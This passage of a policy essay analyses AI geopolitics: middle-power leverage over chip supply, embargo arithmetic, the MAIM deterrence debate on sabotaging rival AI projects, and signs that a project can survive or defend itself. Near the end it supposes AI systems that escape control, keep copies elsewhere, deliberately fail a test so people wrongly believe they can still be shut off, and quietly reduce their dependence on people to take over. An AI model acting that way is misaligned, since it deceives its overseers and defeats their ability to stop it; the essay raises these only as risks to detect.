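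guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes pooling the middle powers' leverage first and using it to bargain for access. If the coalition fell apart, it would have found out without spending $500 billion, and if it held, the same countries could go on to build a model.

The best test so far, the 2022 to 2024 negotiations over Dutch exports to China, is discouraging. The United States delayed using a rule that gives it control over foreign goods made with American technology. In Dylan's interviews, none of the former American officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay. They mostly wanted to preserve the alliance. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and depends on American technology throughout, so a Dutch cutoff would probably have ruined ASML before it changed American policy.

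Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it controls something the stronger country can't easily replace, cutting off the supply would hurt that country more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand retaliation. The Netherlands met only the first condition. A coalition might do better on the other two, since its members could share the losses and the United States would have to retaliate against all of them.

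Leicht doubts that the most useful members, South Korea, Japan and Britain, would reliably join, because they value their separate relationships with Washington. Without South Korea, the coalition would have little control over the supply of memory chips. Washington could also offer individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls to leave. The existing American-led supply-chain group, Pax Silica, wouldn't hold such a coalition together. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls its approach transactional.

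Even a united coalition's supply cutoff would take effect more slowly than an American withdrawal of access to models. Washington's June order took effect almost at once, because access to a model has to be supplied continuously. A refusal to sell lithography machines or memory would take months or years to reduce America's supply of chips. Middle powers could reduce this disadvantage by insisting on working copies of the models in data centres they control, because those copies would keep running after Washington withdrew access to newer ones.

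The bargain expires when the United States passes the physical growth threshold and can expand its AI industry without the middle powers' machines, memory and chips. Passing the survival threshold doesn't end the bargain, because American companies would still want more chips even though they could already run their existing data centres for years without ASML. Software growth could end the bargain sooner if AI running on existing chips helped American engineers replace ASML's machines.

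Middle powers would therefore get better terms by bargaining early, and Forethought's newsletter warns that their leverage shrinks with every delay. It also suggests that allies could make the deal last longer by demanding kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise. With that threat of force, the deal would last until the United States could defend itself against the kill switches, even if it stopped needing the allies' supplies before then.

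### A project with three years of chips

Suppose a state programme runs on 500,000 chips and installs another 100,000 every year. It has 300,000 new chips in storage when a coalition of its suppliers imposes an embargo. The programme immediately starts building its own chip industry, which will take five years to reach an output of 100,000 chips a year.

The embargo has no effect on the programme's computing power for three years. The programme then runs out of stored chips, two years before its own factories are ready. At the failure rates estimated from Meta's training jobs, it loses 6 to 17 per cent of its working chips over those two years, but it can keep running the rest and improving its software.

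The embargo slows the programme and can briefly freeze it, but can't halt it. Ignoring failures, the programme has 800,000 chips after five years instead of a million. It could avoid the two-year freeze by installing 60,000 chips a year from the start, but would still end up with 800,000.

If the programme needs B years to make its own chips, has S years' worth in storage and can still get a share q of its needs from smugglers or defecting suppliers, the shortage lasts

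B − S/(1 − q) years

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Small changes make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Stored chips last | Own chips arrive after | Shortage | Chips denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years | 200,000 |
| The coalition gives a year's warning, and the programme buys twice as many chips and starts building | 4 years | 4 years | None | None |
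| A defector supplies 40 per cent of the chips it needs | 5 years | 5 years | None | None |
| The embargo spurs it to finish a year early | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year | 100,000 |
| The coalition also withholds chipmaking machines and servicing | 3 years | 8 years (assumed) | 5 years | 500,000 |

The coalition loses money from the first day, but the programme would not run short of chips until three years later. Over five years, the coalition gives up 500,000 sales, or 100,000 a year, to deny the programme 200,000 chips. Suppose the coalition has three sellers, any of which could supply the programme alone, and each again has a 90 per cent chance of holding firm in any year. The chance that all three are still holding firm after three years is only about 39 per cent.

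The coalition may get more from the embargo by bargaining. If the programme expects the embargo to hold, it should accept any terms that would harm it less than a two-year shortage would. The pressure is greatest at the end of the third year, just before the shortage begins. A year later, only one year of the shortage remains. An offer on the first day might still succeed, since accepting it could save the programme the cost of building an entire chip industry.

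The coalition's future leverage then depends largely on whether the deal lets the programme keep building its own chip factories. If the programme abandons them in return for chips, it will need another five years whenever it starts again, so the coalition keeps its leverage. If it finishes them while buying the coalition's chips, the coalition will lose that leverage within five years.

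## Threats to attack an AI project before it can defend itself

Once a project can outlast an embargo, outsiders who want to stop it have to use force or give up. Force can still work until the project passes the defence threshold. But the project may be building air defences, dispersing its sites or digging bunkers, so an attack that would succeed this year might fail in two years. Outsiders who expect this have a reason to attack early, before they know whether the project is dangerous.

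Many state programmes are already in this position with respect to foreign rivals, because they get their electricity and technicians at home. A foreign chip embargo can slow such a programme but can't shut it down. A company's own government has less reason to hurry, since it can send the police or disconnect the power without starting a war.

### The cost of attacking now and of waiting

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's project will turn out to be dangerous. A dangerous project that nobody stopped would do the state 100 units of harm. Attacking the project would bring the state 10 units of harm, including the likely retaliation, and an attack today would have an 80 per cent chance of working.

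If the state attacks today, it pays 10 for certain. There is also a 4 per cent chance that the project is dangerous and survives the attack, which adds another 4, for an expected cost of 14. If the state waits, it finds out whether the project is dangerous and attacks only if it is. By then, however, the project may be better protected:

| Chance that a later attack works | Expected cost of attacking now | Expected cost of waiting |
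|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 60% | 14 | 10 |
| 40% | 14 | 14 |
| 20% | 14 | 18 |

Let q be the chance that the project is dangerous, L the loss if it is and nobody stops it, and C the cost of an attack. If an early attack works with probability p₁ and a late one with probability p₂, and a late attack would still be worth making, attacking now is cheaper when

(1 − q)C < q(p₁ − p₂)L

The left side is the expected loss from attacking unnecessarily, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking too late. If the project's protection isn't improving, p₁ equals p₂ and waiting is always better. Outsiders therefore have no reason to hurry to attack an undefended project with no plans to build defences, provided they would recognise the danger in time.

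A supply cutoff that could halt the project would also reduce the state's loss from waiting. If the cutoff itself meant a loss of 2 units and had the same 80 per cent chance of working, the loss from waiting would be only 4.4 units, however good the project's air defences became. Once the project passes the survival threshold, the state can no longer halt it this way.

The result also depends on how bad the state thinks the danger is, so two governments with the same intelligence reports could reach opposite decisions. If attacking a nuclear-armed rival brings a loss of 50 instead of 10, an attack today has an expected loss of 54, compared with 20 for leaving the project alone. But if the state fears conquest and puts the loss from the danger at 1,000, the expected loss is 90 for attacking today and 130 for waiting, assuming a later attack has a 40 per cent chance of working.

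### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and they want to turn those threats into stable deterrence.

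Their forecast has four main premises:

- A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents.
- The rivals couldn't trust it not to, so they would rather risk a conflict than let it finish.
- Large AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage.
- The leading state, knowing all this, would rather hold back than lose its project or fight a war.

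Hendrycks and his co-authors also worry that a state could lose control of its superintelligence, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies. They think a state would most likely reach superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI.

A state that saw a rival attempting this could respond in steps, which *Superintelligence Strategy* arranges as an escalation ladder:

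1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by spoiling training runs.
3. Attack its data centres or their power supply openly with cyberattacks.
4. Destroy data centres physically.
5. Threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out two advantages of escalating gradually. The target gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker learns whether a milder method is enough.

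The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAD deters a nuclear attack through the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

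MAIM works only while AI projects remain below the defence threshold, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states not to harden them. They cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union both stayed vulnerable. They also want states to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They expect that burying data centres would be slow and expensive, and that rivals could attack before the work was finished.

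Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could also pressure a rival by cutting it off from the best AI hardware for months or even years, because the supply chains for that hardware are easy to disrupt. A cutoff would delay repairs after sabotage, but it wouldn't switch off existing chips.

China would lose this second source of pressure on American projects if the United States followed other advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns about America's dependence on Taiwanese chips and recommends making more at home. China could attack the new factories, but that would be a much graver step than blocking exports.

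### Red lines, spying and speed

AI improves in many small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that such gradual progress leaves no clear point at which to attack. A state could add a few more chips and train slightly larger models each month without ever doing anything that seemed to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough red line, and that deterrence can also work without a clear red line. The United States has hinted that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

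Their red line is less clear than it sounds. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If that share reaches 80 per cent, a rival will have to decide whether the remaining 20 per cent matters, probably using figures the company chose to publish. Vague threats can still deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja say. But their example also counts against MAIM, because the same American hint could deter China from sabotaging an American AI project.

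Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can tell when a project has crossed it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, notes that outsiders can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies who watched only for large data centres could miss a similar advance.

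Arnold also describes how uncertainty could lead both sides to attack. Each side might expect an attack if its rival believed it was close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first. Spying could add to the tension, since an agent sent to check on a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. Any race would involve poor information, but a threat to attack makes mistakes more dangerous. A state that has promised to attack has to decide whether its evidence is good enough, when without that promise it could wait for more. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls warning in an earlier RAND essay, written with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

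Inspections would improve the evidence, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threatening sabotage to get them. Abecassis considers this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect them.

A state could avoid this circularity by threatening to attack a project for turning inspectors away, since everyone would notice a refusal. But the state would then have to be willing to attack a project that might be harmless. Abecassis says that threats against such targets amount to blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

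He also doubts that outsiders would have time to identify an intelligence recursion and act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Estimates by Chan and colleagues support this reply, since progress in their central case took about 17 months to become ten times as fast.

Still, climbing an escalation ladder takes time. If a recursion takes six months, and outsiders need two months to notice it and one month for each of four steps, they finish the last step just as the project succeeds. If the recursion takes a year, they have six months to spare. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer therefore holds for the slower projections, but a state that took the faster ones seriously would have to skip steps or choose an earlier red line.

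Abecassis prefers to draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders could see a violation sooner and would have longer to respond, but this earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits. He later co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development but leave people free to use current, safe applications.

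### What sabotage could achieve

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that outsiders could stop a dangerous project even if they identified it in time, because its owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere, or continue in a hidden or underground facility. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

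Cyberattacks can reach distant targets more easily, but they may not reach enough of them. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Operators who noticed a similar attack on AI chips could cut the power before the attack spread. Abecassis has seen exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. In these, both sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

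Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects are much easier to attack than to protect. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. This is a good answer for now, especially for training, which needs many chips close together. It would weaken if developers learned to train well across many small sites.

Sabotage can be useful even if it only delays a project. If each successful attack sets a project back by two months of work and an enemy manages one every three months, a project that needs a year of work will take three years. But the enemy has to keep attacking for all three years, or use the delay to catch up.

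Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its AI programme loses essentially the same thing as a state whose programme is successfully sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

The objection is strongest for a cyberattack that ruins one training run, because the state keeps its chips and can start again. It is weaker for a missile strike, which ends the attempt at superintelligence, destroys the data centres and may start a war. A state that gives up the attempt instead can still use its data centres for medicine, business and ordinary military work.

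Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to an intelligence recursion. This is plausible, but it defends a weaker claim than the original, because slowing a determined state makes it less likely to succeed without deterring it from trying.

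Rehman and his colleagues also call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate the world is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Whether they are right depends on what the project is doing. Few governments would accept self-defence as a reason for bombing a company that said it was developing medicines, unless the attacker could show that the company was doing something else.

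Whether MAIM's threats work also depends on who controls the project. They can influence a government, which has much to lose, and through it the companies it controls. They may have no effect on AI systems that have already escaped human control, which might not believe the threats or might have copies elsewhere. If systems had escaped, the host government might want the data centre shut down as much as its rivals did, and could disconnect it without a foreign attack.

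### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would run a great risk by attacking the other's data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but argues that they probably would not do so here. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what the paper calls "ostensibly harmless activity".

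In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI won't let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet, and the attacker can't rehearse the real attack. If Fearon is right, such a power still can't be conquered safely if it falls behind in AI, so it has less reason to attack early.

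But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of disarmament could provoke an attack even if disarmament was technically impossible. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney assigns probabilities to these disputed points. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, he puts the chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks at about 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest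 that even a critic of MAIM can take the possibility of such attacks seriously.

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, and Ukraine's attacks did not provoke Russia into using its nuclear weapons. These events partly counter Wildeford and Delaney's earlier argument about norms, that most people see missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

Russia's response to Ukraine's attack on Yandex's data centres is a poor guide to how America would respond if China bombed an American AI laboratory in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so one more strike added little to the risk of escalation. Ukraine could also reach the data centres with drones from its own territory. Nobody thought that Yandex was about to build a superintelligence, so Russia was not losing a chance to dominate the world.

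The strikes are better evidence about what would happen if the United States and China were already at war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun over Taiwan. Such a war could also stop the supply of advanced Taiwanese chips, which would make damaged sites harder to restore.

### Staying vulnerable or becoming hard to attack

Several critics of MAIM advise the opposite on defence. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

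Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each promise not to attack the other's AI, while dispersing and defending their own facilities and keeping the ability to retaliate. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither side will face a single moment at which it must attack or submit. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and suggests developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

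Hendrycks and Khoja see hardening itself as a danger. They say that if a state protects its projects while refusing inspections and ignoring earlier warnings, its rivals will have ample evidence of hostile intentions. But the threats that MAIM relies on would make a state fear sabotage, which would give it good reason to protect its projects even if it has no plans to dominate anyone.

The cost comparison helps explain why both sides are partly right. Rivals have time to wait if a project will remain easy to attack, and they gain little by striking one that is already very hard to attack. The danger is greatest while a project is going from easy to very hard to attack, because an early attack is then much more likely to succeed than a late one.

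A state could reduce this danger by hardening its projects slowly enough for outsiders to learn what the projects are for. Suppose the chance that an attack works falls steadily from 80 to 20 per cent over six years, and outsiders need one year to find out whether the project is dangerous. Waiting that year lowers their chance of success by ten percentage points. In the earlier example, that adds 2 units to their expected loss, while the expected loss from an unnecessary attack is 8, so they should wait. If the project completed all its defences within that year, waiting would lower their chance of success by 60 points and add 12 units to their expected loss, so they would be better off attacking at once.

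Fear of sabotage could instead make a state build its defences as quickly and secretly as it can. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race. In its basic game, both sides do best by sabotaging each other. Cooperation can become possible when the game includes risks that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control.

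### Signs that a project has passed a threshold

Outsiders have to know which threshold a project has passed to choose between a cutoff, a threat and an attack. Satellites, customs records and company accounts can reveal many of the relevant stocks and machines, but most of the signs also have innocent explanations:

| Threshold | Sign | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Months of stored fuel, or its own power plants | The grid is unreliable, or the law requires new data centres to provide their own power |
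| Survival | Large stocks of chips and spare parts | The owner is preparing a cloud service, or expects late deliveries |
| Software growth | Better models from the same number of chips | The project has rented or smuggled chips that nobody counted |
| Physical growth | Domestic chip output greater than losses | The factories still need foreign memory and servicing |
| Physical growth | Many robots in mines and factories | People still repair them, or customers bought them for research and publicity |
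| Defence | Underground or widely scattered data centres | The owner fears an unrelated war, or wants to be near its customers |
| Defence | Air defences nearby | They protect a neighbouring city or power station |

Some signs, such as the size of a site's fuel tanks, allow a rough estimate of how long it could keep running. A 100-megawatt site burns about 600,000 litres of diesel a day, so tanks holding 18 million litres would last 30 days. This estimate is wrong if the tanks are half empty or the site can also get gas from a pipeline.

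Evidence for one threshold can mislead about another. For example, a warehouse full of chips may indicate that a project can keep growing, but not that it can defend itself against missiles. Software growth is the hardest to observe, because a better training method may exist only in a few files and in researchers' heads.

Arnold gives an example of a false alarm that could start a conflict. American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China retaliates.

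False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the warning sign is fairly reliable. Suppose that 5 per cent of large projects are dangerous, and that 80 per cent of dangerous projects but only 20 per cent of harmless ones stockpile chips. Among 1,000 large projects, 40 dangerous ones and 190 harmless ones would have stockpiles, so only about 17 per cent of the projects with stockpiles would be dangerous.

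That could still make an attack look worthwhile. In the first example, if an attack today has an 80 per cent chance of working and a later one only 20 per cent, attacking now has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of danger is above 14 per cent. A state following that rule would attack every project with a stockpile, and would be wrong about five times in six.

A second sign would help. If 60 per cent of the dangerous stockpilers were also building underground, compared with 5 per cent of the harmless ones, about 70 per cent of the projects with both signs would be dangerous. But this estimate holds only if harmless projects rarely have both signs for the same reason. After the attacks of 2026, an ordinary cloud company in a threatened country might well store spare chips and move underground.

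Inspectors could check what the chips were doing and whether the factories depended on foreign parts, but their reports might not always ease tensions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, finds that verification slows the race while AI is in development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. If an inspection showed that a project was months away from the defence threshold, it could fail to reassure anyone, and rivals might learn from it when to attack.

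Whether a project can keep growing physically without people will be especially hard to judge during the ambiguous period Cotra expects in Planned Obsolescence, when nobody will know how replaceable the remaining people are. Outsiders who wrongly think those people are essential may rely on a strike or boycott that no longer works, while outsiders who wrongly think they are unnecessary may attack a project they could have stopped by calling the workers home.

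One test would be to withdraw the workers from a single mine or power plant for several months and see whether it kept running. A successful test would show that the machines could run that site, but not that they could make its spare parts or cope with a rare breakdown. AI systems acting against human wishes could also fail the test deliberately, so that people would still believe a cutoff could stop the systems when it no longer could.

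Cotra suggests watching what such systems try to do. An AI trying to take over would have to make itself less dependent on people, and people might notice its attempts before they succeeded. They could investigate suspicious purchases of power equipment or unexplained control of a robot factory while they could still disconnect the AI without an attack.

The length of this uncertain period may matter as much as how it ends. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that a long period of ambiguity about rivals' AI is the main source of danger, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments careless about safety. Openness would reduce the uncertainty without anyone having to hurry, but a project that fears attack has good reason to hide how close it is to being able to defend itself.
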